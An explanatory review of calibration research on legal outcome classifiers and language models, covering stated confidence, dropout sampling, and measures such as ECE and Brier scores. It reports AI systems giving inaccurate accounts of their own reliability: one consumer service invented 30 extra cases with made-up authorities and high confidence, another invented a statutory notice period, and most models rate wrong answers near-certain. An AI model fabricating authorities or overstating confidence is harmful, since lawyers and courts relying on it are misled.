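Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, compared how well a classifier and people predicted the outcomes of American class actions. The team, mostly from the legal technology company Darrow, collected about 10,800 complaints. Employees with legal expertise and final-year law students read 200 of them, predicted whether the plaintiffs would win, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were right in 53% of the cases, and in 60% of the 45 cases they rated 4 or 5. Longformer, a neural network that read only the beginning of long complaints, was right in 63% of the 200.

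Semo and colleagues plotted the experts' ratings beside the network's scores and reported an expected calibration error of 17.5 points for the experts and 5.1 for the network. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because a rating of 1 to 5 isn't a probability, so the experts' error depends on the percentage assigned to each rating. Settlements also make up about 99% of the "wins", and a lawyer who judges a claim weak may be right even if the company pays to end the case.

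Networks in general did no better than the experts. Four BERT-type networks, tested on the allegations from the same collection, were right about 65% of the time and had calibration errors of 23 to 28 points. If most of that error was overconfidence, their average confidence was around 90%. Simply rescaling the scores cut the errors to between 2 and 5 points, so most of the problem was the size of the log-odds.

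In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested whether confidence scores could identify which Strasbourg cases a system should leave to a person. They trained five networks on 9,000 cases from 2001–2016 and tested them on 1,000 from 2017–2019. Each network made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of 14 articles. They compared the ordinary confidence score with three others based on dropout.

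Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off when they use the network, but in dropout sampling they leave it on and run the same case several times (ten in this study). If all ten runs give about 0.99, the prediction is stable. If they range from 0.55 to 0.99, the single score of 0.99 depended partly on one particular set of connections.

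To compare the methods, Santosh and colleagues tested each network on only its most confident predictions, then on gradually more, and recorded the error rate at each stage. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for predicting which articles the Court found violated, and a lower area is better. For the dropout columns, they measured confidence by how much the ten runs disagreed. For the penalty columns, they penalized the network during training whenever it was more confident about a wrong prediction than about a right one.

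| Network | Ordinary score | Dropout | Ordinary score, with penalty | Dropout, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19.8 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| LegalBERT | 15.4 | 10.1 | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 15.0 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| LexLM, smaller | 20.0 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 11.3 |
| LexLM, larger | 22.8 | 10.3 | 26.0 | 9.2 |

Dropout sampling helped every network and helped the larger LexLM most. The penalty made the ordinary score worse for three of the five networks on this task, although Santosh and colleagues recommend it because it improved the results averaged over all settings. Adding the expected calibration error to the training target made the ordinary score worse for all five.

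They also conclude that larger models are overconfident. That conclusion rests on one pair of networks, and the larger LexLM did better than the smaller one on the easier task of identifying which articles the applicant had invoked. The curve also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all the log-odds would leave it unchanged. The experiment does show that the larger network made too many of its mistakes among its most confident predictions. No one appears to have repeated it on newer models.

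*BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve dropout sampling by treating the share of the network to switch off as uncertain and by transforming the inputs. With all the training data, the four networks' Brier scores on Strasbourg cases improved by only 0.001 to 0.004, from starting values of 0.128 to 0.149. This seems to be the data set with the formulaic opening sentences, so the scores may partly reflect how well the networks recognised inadmissible cases.

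A second task, deciding whether a sentence from an American judgment overrules a precedent, gave a more useful result. When Azam and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the test sentences in plainer language, the Brier score of LegalBERT with standard dropout sampling worsened from 0.023 to 0.125, and the score with their own method worsened from 0.022 to 0.073. The paraphrases were supposed to keep the same legal meaning, so much of the original confidence depended on familiar wording.

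Their best-known figure, an accuracy gain of up to 27%, applies only to the network's low-confidence predictions. They obtained it by asking ChatGPT to rewrite those sentences in more legal language. A network whose confidence rises when a sentence sounds more like a judgment is not a safe guide to the sentence's content. The rewriting may also have made the answer more explicit.

### Telling the causes apart

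Each cause leaves a different pattern when a tester compares average confidence with accuracy.

| Cause | Held-out cases from the same court and years | Result that points to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training went on too long | Confidence well above accuracy | Both are near 100% on the training cases |
| Accidental wording | May agree | The score changes sharply when the wording is removed |
| Unfamiliar cases | May agree | Accuracy falls on later years or another court, and confidence does not |
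| Different mix of outcomes | May agree | One shift of the log-odds closes most of the gap on the new cases |

Suppose a classifier averages 99% confidence on its training cases and 97% on held-out ones, while its accuracy drops from 99% to 75%. The 22-point gap between confidence and accuracy on the held-out cases suggests that the classifier fitted its training cases too closely. A developer can confirm this by plotting the held-out log loss after each pass through the training data. If the loss falls and then rises, an earlier version of the classifier will give better probabilities.

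A tester can detect changes over time by evaluating the classifier on each year's cases separately. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does this with nine yearly groups from 2010 to 2018 and tracks discrimination as well as calibration. If AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is steady and only calibration worsens, the mix of outcomes may have changed, and adjusting the scores may be enough. If AUROC falls too, no adjustment that keeps the order of the scores will restore it, and the developer probably has to retrain the classifier.

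A tester can quickly check what a high score means by running the classifier on irrelevant text. If a cake recipe gets a 0.99 chance of a violation, the same score on a real file does not show that the file contains evidence of one. The tester can also shuffle the words of a real case. A program that counts single words will give the same score by design, but if a neural network still gives 0.99, it is probably relying on vocabulary alone. Removing or paraphrasing one suspicious sentence in a real file is a fairer test, because scrambled text is unlike any training case.

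A developer can estimate how much of a score is due to chance by training the same network several times with different random starting weights and comparing the scores for each case. If five copies give 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30, the average is 0.78, but a system that used only the first copy would have reported 99%. The differences between copies can be large; when Ovcharov trained each network three times, the standard deviation of macro-F1 reached 8.1 points in one test. A word-weight classifier with a penalty on large weights reaches nearly the same weights from any starting point, so the developer has to train each copy on a different sample of the training cases.

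Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than disagreement. Five copies trained on the 2,600 inadmissible cases would probably all learn to rely on the same opening sentence and give the same score near 0. Combining different models has limits too. The four-model classifier in Floro and colleagues' test was poorly calibrated even on the undisputed pairs.

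## Language models that state near-total confidence

A trained classifier calculates its score, but a language model writes its stated confidence as text, without having to calculate anything first. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from their training text how people express certainty, rather than how often those people are right. Most experiments fit that argument. Stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

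### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

Suppose a model is asked whether a state violated Article 10, answers "yes", and states a confidence of 95%. A tester can often get two other numbers for the same answer.

One number is the token probability. Language models write in small units called tokens, and before writing each one they compute a probability for every possible token. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and "no" 0.20, and it answers "yes", the token probability of the answer is 0.80. The other number is agreement. The tester asks the same question ten times in separate conversations, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts the verdicts. If seven of the ten are "yes", agreement is 70%.

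The probability of the answer token depends on where in the output the tester measures it. After a page of reasoning that concludes against the state, "yes" gets a probability near 1, even if the model was equally likely to reach the opposite conclusion. Measuring agreement across repeated runs reveals this uncertainty because each run produces new reasoning. But a model that has learned a wrong rule will apply it in every run, so ten identical verdicts can all be wrong.

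In tests on small models, stated confidence has been the least informative of the three measures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the probabilities of the first token. The paper also reports 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but that score is based on how many of the ten were correct, which requires an answer key. In a pending case, a tester can count only how many answers agree.

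In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. They measured agreement among the model's answers without an answer key. Agreement across five answers had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on school mathematics, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for stated confidence. On a larger set of factual questions, stated confidence averaged 98.8, with a calibration error of 70 points, so the model must have been right on only about 29% of them.

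### A few favourite values

Larger models also use very little of the confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models over 3,000 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model had to rate its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

| Model | Most common score | Share of answers with it | Right when it gave that score | Different scores used |
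|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 28 |

Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so a confidence score of 100 was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but the other figures show that it could not have been above about 0.62, because more than half of Gemini's wrong answers and most of its right ones were tied at 100.

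Models continued to favor round numbers when Dai and Wang changed the limits of the confidence scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, 82% of Gemini's scores were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's scores fell well outside the range. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. In the two open models whose token probabilities they examined, multiples of five had over 90% of the probability among the top candidates for the score.

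A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model. Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.11 and GPT-5.2's from 0.08 to 0.05, and the scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better. Part of the gain comes from how the error is calculated when many scores are tied. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, the error fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with the usual groups, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with groups of equal size. The shorter scale is easy to try, but its steps are five percentage points, so it cannot distinguish 96% from 99%.

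Confidence scores cluster even more tightly near the top of the scale in small open models, which a court might run on its own computers to keep files confidential. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven such models on 524 trivia questions, with the predictions and analysis registered in advance. On average, 91.7% of the scores were 95 or higher, although the models were right only 59–76% of the time. Two of the models never gave a score below 50. Token probability predicted almost none of the variation in the scores.

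Cacioli also tried replacing the number with ten verbal categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. Because the new instruction disrupted the answers themselves, anyone who changes how a system asks for confidence needs to measure its accuracy again.

### Larger and newer models

A model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On easier science and reading questions, most were underconfident. This pattern appears whenever confidence responds too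 weakly to difficulty, and people show it too.

In one of their tests, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, then state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. As in forecasting a court's decision, even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. They computed the true chance from American life tables. Models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stated an average chance of 53.5% when the true average was 54.2%. Ordinary chat models stated an average of 66.5% when the true average was 52.8%. Reasoning models can evidently state moderate probabilities when a question is plainly statistical.

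Language models state low confidence less readily when a question has a definite answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a large set of mathematics problems and sampled ten answers to each. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

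In September 2026, Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* compared the leading models of six companies on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole set. The table covers the answers to which a model assigned a confidence between 90 and 100, which were the large majority for every model.

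| Model | Relevant documents: average confidence | Relevant documents: right | Whole folder: average confidence | Whole folder: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 82.9% | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9 | 85.2% | 99.0 | 79.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 97.6 | 85.6% | 97.4 | 78.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.8 | 92.9% | 93.1 | 91.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.4 | 95.2% | 94.0 | 93.4% |

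Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, and 17% of them were wrong. Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence below 90 for 26 of its answers, and the rest were right about as often as its stated confidence implied. It was overconfident on the 20 answers it scored in the eighties, which had an average confidence of 86 but were right 65% of the time.

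The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because Sánchez's automatic marking rejected some correct answers for their form, such as a date written another way, and three of the 41 questions were faulty. A provisional re-marking lowered the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%, which is still high.

The same model can be calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy when telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. On Sánchez's documents, its average confidence was about 16 points too high. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna were overconfident by 16 and 18 points when spotting unsupported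 statements in AI-written text. Among the specialised models in that study, the set of questions explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. A vendor's calibration figure from a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the same model will be on employment claims.

Overconfident scores may still rank answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open mathematical conjectures and then attempt 87 of them. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. But when *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age, five stated confidence that was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

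### Confidence in legal answers

Tests of stated confidence on legal questions are fewer and smaller. The largest is a pilot in *Commit or Abstain?*, the study in which models choose the correct holding of a cited case. The pilot gave GPT-6 Luna 1,000 items and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. In one version, the correct holding was missing from the options, so the right response was to decline. Luna picked a holding in 60% of these items, with an average confidence of 91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised models that choose among fixed options. Rejecting every answer with a confidence below 90 removed many of the wrong picks, so the scores contained some information, but finding that threshold required cases with known answers.

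In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three consumer services on Indian contract law in early 2026. They wrote 60 short fact patterns, most based on decided cases with names and dates removed, and asked each service for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence from 1 to 10.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity (Sonar) | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
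| Right, all 60 cases | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Wrong | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong, with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Right, 50 cases on older law | 46 | 40 | 36 |
| Right, 10 cases on the amended statute | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong answers a confidence of 9 or 10. A lawyer who double-checked only answers below 9 would have caught none of these errors, but would have caught five of Perplexity's 14 and three of ChatGPT's seven. The study does not report how many correct answers got a 9 or 10. If Meta AI gave every answer at least a 9, then its high confidence in the wrong ones follows from that and isn't further evidence of how it treats mistakes.

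The last row concerns a 2018 amendment on specific performance, an order that makes a party carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian courts used to have discretion over such orders, and the amendment made specific performance the normal remedy, with exceptions. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% on the older law to 70% on the amendment, Perplexity's from 80% to 60% and Meta AI's from 72% to 50%. In one case Perplexity produced a made-up seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

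John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the training text outweigh the newer statute, though they acknowledge that their test cannot establish this. The drop in correct answers could also easily be due to chance, since each service got only one fewer case right on the amended statute than on the previous topic (damages and contract terms), and each topic had only ten cases.

The prompt's wording also limits what the study can show. John and colleagues told each service to act as a "Senior Jurist" equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict, and they accept that this may have raised the scores. A definitive verdict was wrong for at least one of their cases. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024, so a sound answer would have described the point as unsettled.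 Meta AI treated it as settled and gave a confidence of 10, but that may reflect the instruction to be definitive.

The study does not formally estimate calibration, and a score of 9 on a scale from 1 to 10 does not necessarily mean a 90% probability. If the scores are treated as probabilities, ChatGPT was overconfident by about 6 percentage points, Perplexity by 11 and Meta AI by 23. These rough figures are in the range that larger studies found in other fields.

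A stated confidence score can mean little. During the test, Meta AI continued past the last of the 60 cases and invented 30 more, each with a verdict, a made-up legal authority and a high confidence score. The service was reproducing the score as part of the format, just as it reproduced the heading.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

A high score means even less if a small change to the question reverses the verdict. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal language, a use some American judges and scholars had proposed. Each question, such as whether a term in a legal text covers a certain situation, had two possible answers. Subtle changes to the prompt changed the models' answers, and even the best models predicted native speakers' judgments poorly. A later version, *Prompting from the bench*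 (2025), adds that some models gave the same answer to nearly every question, regardless of the facts. The models are now old, and the study compared their answers with human opinion, not court rulings.

Contradictory answers limit how well calibrated a model can be, even when the correct answer is unknown. Suppose a model is asked whether a policy's wording covers a stolen electric scooter, and it answers yes with 95% confidence. Asked in a new conversation whether the same wording excludes the scooter, it also answers yes with 95% confidence. One of the two answers must be wrong, so the model's accuracy across the pair is 50%, far below its stated confidence.

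### Why the scores are so high

Imitation explains the shape of the scores well. In any large collection of text, people write "I'm 95% sure" much more often than "I'm 83% sure". A model that reproduces this pattern will favour round, high numbers even on an odd scale, as Dai and Wang observed. Imitation explains the differences between models less convincingly, because models learn from similar text, yet Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently on the same documents.

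Those differences may come from the later stages of training. After a model has learned from text, developers usually adjust it by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a program can check. Raters may prefer firm answers to hedged ones, and a reward for correct answers alone gives no credit for admitting doubt. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites 2026 work that found that training on example answers tends to leave confidence calibrated, while training on rewards raises it.

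An experiment by Wang and colleagues only partly supports the idea that rewarding correct answers makes models overconfident. They used such rewards to further train Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Its calibration error rose from 46.9 to 51.5 points on subjects outside the training but fell from 34.4 to 31.5 on mathematics. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, so the extra rewards cannot have been the main cause, although earlier rewards might have been.

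A third explanation is that models' internal activity contains better information about their errors than their stated confidence does. Cacioli trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B while it answered. The best probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence. Cacioli also cites three studies from 2026. One found that models compute a confidence while answering and store it for later. A second found that the internal signal for being right is unrelated to the one that sets the stated confidence, and a third found that particular circuits raise the stated confidence on wrong answers.

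The probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so it may have learned which kinds of question are hard for the model, rather than how to detect internal uncertainty missing from the model's stated confidence. The distinction hardly matters to someone buying a legal tool, because in both cases the confidence the tool displays leaves out information that was available.

### Training models to state better scores

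Developers can train models to state better scores, and the results so far are encouraging but incomplete. One method that Wang and colleagues tested adds a penalty to the reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 0.95 earns −0.90, while the same answer at 0.10 earns −0.01, so the model ought to learn to admit doubt.

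In practice the model learns slowly because it learns only from the scores it produces. If it gives 0.95 in 98 out of 100 attempts, it almost never tries 0.40, even when 0.40 would have received a higher reward. Wang and colleagues proved that the push towards a given score is proportional to how often the model uses that score. After this training, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on average, but its confidence still distinguished poorly between hard and easy problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

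Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They had the model try each problem 50 times and gave each attempt a target confidence halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one, and the average target is still 0.6. They then selected examples so that every target value was equally common. Adding CalibSFT before the penalty reduced the calibration error from 14.5 points to 8.6 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. An 18-point error on unfamiliar subjects is a reason for caution in law, where few questions have answers that a program can check 50 times.

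Training a model to state its confidence can fail if the training examples are poorly chosen. In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B only on questions for which its most common answer was right, so nearly all the confidence targets were 95%. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli retrained the model with the other questions included, the AUROC rose to 0.774, though this test was not preregistered. The retrained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it scored at 95% and 22% of those it scored at 5%, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones well but were still far too extreme. Its accuracy on trivia also dropped from 57% to 50%.

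Most courts and law firms use commercial models that they cannot retrain this way, but they can ask the vendor whether it trained the model's confidence scores on legal questions and whether those included questions the model got wrong.

### Testing a stated confidence

A tester should use the automated legal system's exact prompt, since its wording affects the confidence scores, and look at how the scores are distributed. Cacioli proposes treating the scores as uninformative if they take fewer than three different values or if more than 95% of scores are on the same side of 50. The second rule suits open questions but not two-way verdicts, because confidence in the chosen verdict should never be below 50%. For verdicts, the tester can count how many cases share the most common score and check whether the system is right more often on those cases than on the rest.

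The next step is to vary the request while keeping the cases the same:

- Ask for a score from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100.
- Remove any instruction to act as a senior judge or to be definitive.
- Ask for the probability of a violation and, in a separate conversation, the probability of no violation. The two should add up to about 100%.
- Ask the legal question in the opposite form, so that a consistent model has to change its "yes" to "no".

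If removing the senior judge from the prompt lowers the average confidence score from 96 to 80, at least 16 points of the original score came from the wording itself or from something else the wording changed, such as the verdicts. Comparing the two prompts' accuracy on cases with known outcomes shows which.

Repeating each case is the most informative test, and part of it works without knowing how the cases ended. The tester runs every case ten times, each in a new conversation with the randomness setting above zero, and records the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. The share of correct runs cannot be higher than that, whichever verdict is correct. If the stated confidence averages 97% and the most common verdict averages 88% of runs, accuracy is at most 88%, and the system is overconfident by at least 9 points on those runs.

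The true gap may be much larger, since a system can repeat the same wrong verdict. If the system normally runs with randomness set to zero, repeated answers will almost always agree, so the test shows little. In that case, rewording the facts slightly between runs is a better way to vary the answers.

The test set should also include questions with no settled answer, because ordinary benchmarks leave them out and real disputes often depend on them. Some can concern a point on which courts have disagreed, such as the reach of the Indian amendment. Others can omit a fact that the outcome depends on, such as the date of dismissal in a claim with a time limit, or cite a nonexistent section of a statute. A useful system gives an intermediate probability where courts have disagreed, asks for the missing fact where one is omitted, and rejects the false citation.

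Small models of similar size differed widely in how often they confidently answered questions with false premises. Pandey and colleagues asked 110 such questions, which assumed, for example, that an invented person or thing existed. Apple's model gave a confident answer to 69% of them, compared with 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. The study also included 150 ordinary questions as a control. A legal test needs a control too, because otherwise a system that declined every question would get a perfect result. The simplest control is the same case file with the missing fact restored. If the score is 95 both with and without the date of dismissal, it does not depend on the evidence that decides the case.

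## Measuring calibration with reliability diagrams and scoring rules

Once the raw scores and the reference answers are in one file, a tester can measure how far they disagree. Different measures penalise different things, which is easiest to see by applying them all to the same cases. Suppose a system picks one of two verdicts in each of 100 cases and reports its confidence in that verdict, using only four different scores.

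| Score | Cases | Right | Share right | Score minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40 | 34 | 85% | +0.15 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 24 | 80% | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.00 | 10 | 7 | 70% | −0.70 |

The ten zeros are missing values that the software stored as 0. The system was right in 79 of the 100 cases, and in 72 of the 90 (80%) that have a real score.

### The reliability diagram

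A reliability diagram plots the system's confidence score on the horizontal axis and the share of rulings with that score that were right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

This system's diagram has four points. The point for 0.70 is on the diagonal, and the points for 0.90 and 1.00 are below it, at heights of 0.80 and 0.85. From 0.70 to 1.00, the share of correct rulings rises only half as fast as the score. The zeros produce a point at the left edge, 0.70 above the diagonal. Confidence in a chosen verdict cannot be below 0.5, so a tester who sees such a point should check the raw values.

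The points do not show how many cases each represents, so a bar chart of the counts usually goes underneath. Without it, the 10 cases at 0.00 would look as important as the 40 at 1.00.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each group of cases, the tester takes the gap between the average score and the share right, ignores its sign, and weights it by the group's share of all cases:

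ECE = 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.16.

Without the missing values, the ECE is (40 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.10) / 90 = 0.10. The ten zeros are a tenth of the cases but contribute 0.07 of the total ECE of 0.16. A developer who saw only the total might start retraining the system, even though its largest fault is recording missing values as zeros.

No particular ECE value separates good calibration from bad. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, instead propose a statistical test of whether shifting and stretching the log-odds would make them fit the outcomes significantly better. They corrected the scores of a ten-category image classifier in several ways and checked the results on 2,000 images. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.020 and failed the test, while their own correction gave 0.021 and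 passed. The ECE did not reveal a problem with cats and dogs because it uses only the top category's score, whereas the test uses all ten. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the tester must decide how to treat them before running the test.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

The example has one group for each score. Most classifiers give nearly every case a different score, so the tester has to group neighbouring scores, usually into 10 or 15 ranges of equal width. The same 100 rulings, including the zeros, illustrate how much the choice of ranges matters.

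| Groups | ECE |
|---|---|
| One for each score | 0.16 |
| Two, divided at 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Two, divided at 0.95 | 0.10 |
| One for all cases | 0.02 |

With a single group, the average score is 0.81 and the share of correct judgments is 0.79, so the system looks almost perfectly calibrated. The zeros pull the average down by about as much as the overconfident scores push it up. Merging groups cannot raise the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel and gaps in the same direction add up to the same total. Without the zeros, every gap is zero or positive, so the ECE is 0.10 under all four groupings.

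Very small groups cause the opposite error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 cases scores close to 0.80 that differ only in the fifth decimal, and 80 of its rulings are right. If each case is its own group, the gap is 0.20 for each right ruling and 0.80 for each wrong one, so the ECE is 0.32.

Language models make the problem worse by repeating a few confidence values. Dai and Wang recalculated the ECE of GPT-5.2 on the same general-knowledge answers with different numbers of groups. It was 0.082 with ten groups, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. For Llama 4 Maverick, it rose from 0.115 to 0.145. Going from ten groups to 20 halves the width of each group, so scores of 90 and 95 may fall into separate groups, where their gaps between confidence and accuracy no longer cancel.

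One alternative is to give every group the same number of cases, which avoids empty groups. For Llama 4 Maverick, this lowered the ECE from 0.115 to 0.078, although neither the answers nor the scores had changed. But groups of equal size work badly when many scores are tied. Dividing the 100 rulings into two groups of 50 splits the 30 cases scored at 0.90, putting 20 in the lower group and ten in the upper one, and the scores don't determine which cases go where. If the right and wrong rulings divide in proportion, the ECE is 0.12, but it can range from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the order of the cases in the file.

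*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) sets the number of groups automatically, adding more as long as the share of correct answers never falls from one group to the next. This avoids an arbitrary choice and keeps the groups from becoming so small that chance makes the line zigzag.

The choice of groups does not always affect the conclusion. In Dai and Wang's tests, the 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE with 10, 15 or 20 groups. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on programs that label every pixel of an image, reports that methods kept the same ranking with 20 to 50 groups. A comparison between systems may therefore hold under different groups even when the ECE changes by a quarter. Comparing two vendors' ECEs is risky when they used different groups, and so is treating 0.08 as a fixed property of a system.

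Better grouping cannot fully remove the difficulty. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can estimate the ECE reliably without making assumptions. If every score occurs only once, the tester cannot rule out a system that is always right at 0.8001 and always wrong at 0.8002. The tester has to assume, for example, that the true frequency changes smoothly with the score or that it never falls as the score rises.

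### Isotonic fits

A reliability diagram can be drawn without choosing groups if we assume that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan recommend this method in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020). They drew the usual diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and a sparsely filled group caused a sharp spike in the one with 10 groups.

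Their method, an isotonic fit, starts with each score as its own group, in ascending order. Wherever a group has a lower share of correct rulings than the group below it, the fit merges the two and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until no group has a lower share than the one below it. In the example, the shares are already in order (70%, 80% and 85%), so the fit leaves them unchanged. If 27 of the 30 rulings at 0.90 had been correct instead of 24, the share would have fallen from 90% at 0.90 to 85% at 1.00. The fit would then have merged the two scores and given both a share of 61 out of 70, or 87%.

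The isotonic fit is a staircase, and the data determine which forecasts are grouped into each flat step. In the Niamey rain forecasts from the European weather centre's main system, all forecasts between 17% and 38% formed one step, and it rained on 12.5% of those days. The next step ran from 40% to 81%, with rain on 48.1% of days. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the isotonic fit was closer to the true frequencies than any other grouping they tried, at every sample size.

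An isotonic fit can mislead when its assumption fails, because it assumes that the share of correct judgments never falls as the score rises. Suppose nine of the ten zeros had been right. The true share at 0.00 would be 90%, higher than at any other score, but the fit would merge the zeros with the cases at 0.70 and show 77% for both. This would hide the clearest sign that the zeros are not estimates. If a label is swapped, the share falls across the whole range of scores, and the fit flattens it. The tester should remove missing values and check the direction of the scores before fitting anything.

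### The Brier score

The ECE compares groups. The Brier score penalises each ruling separately, so it requires no groups at all:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right ruling and 0 for a wrong one.

| Score | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 4.2 |
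| 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 7.0 |

The squared errors total 22.3, which gives a Brier score of 0.223 for the 100 cases. Without the ten missing values recorded as 0, the score is 15.3 / 90, or 0.170. The zeros raise the score because seven of those ten rulings were right, and a confidence of 0 in a right ruling gets the maximum penalty.

Two versions of the Brier score are in use. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from classifiers, adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. With two outcomes, this doubles the score, so the same 90 rulings would score 0.340. A reader comparing two reports needs to know which version each one used.

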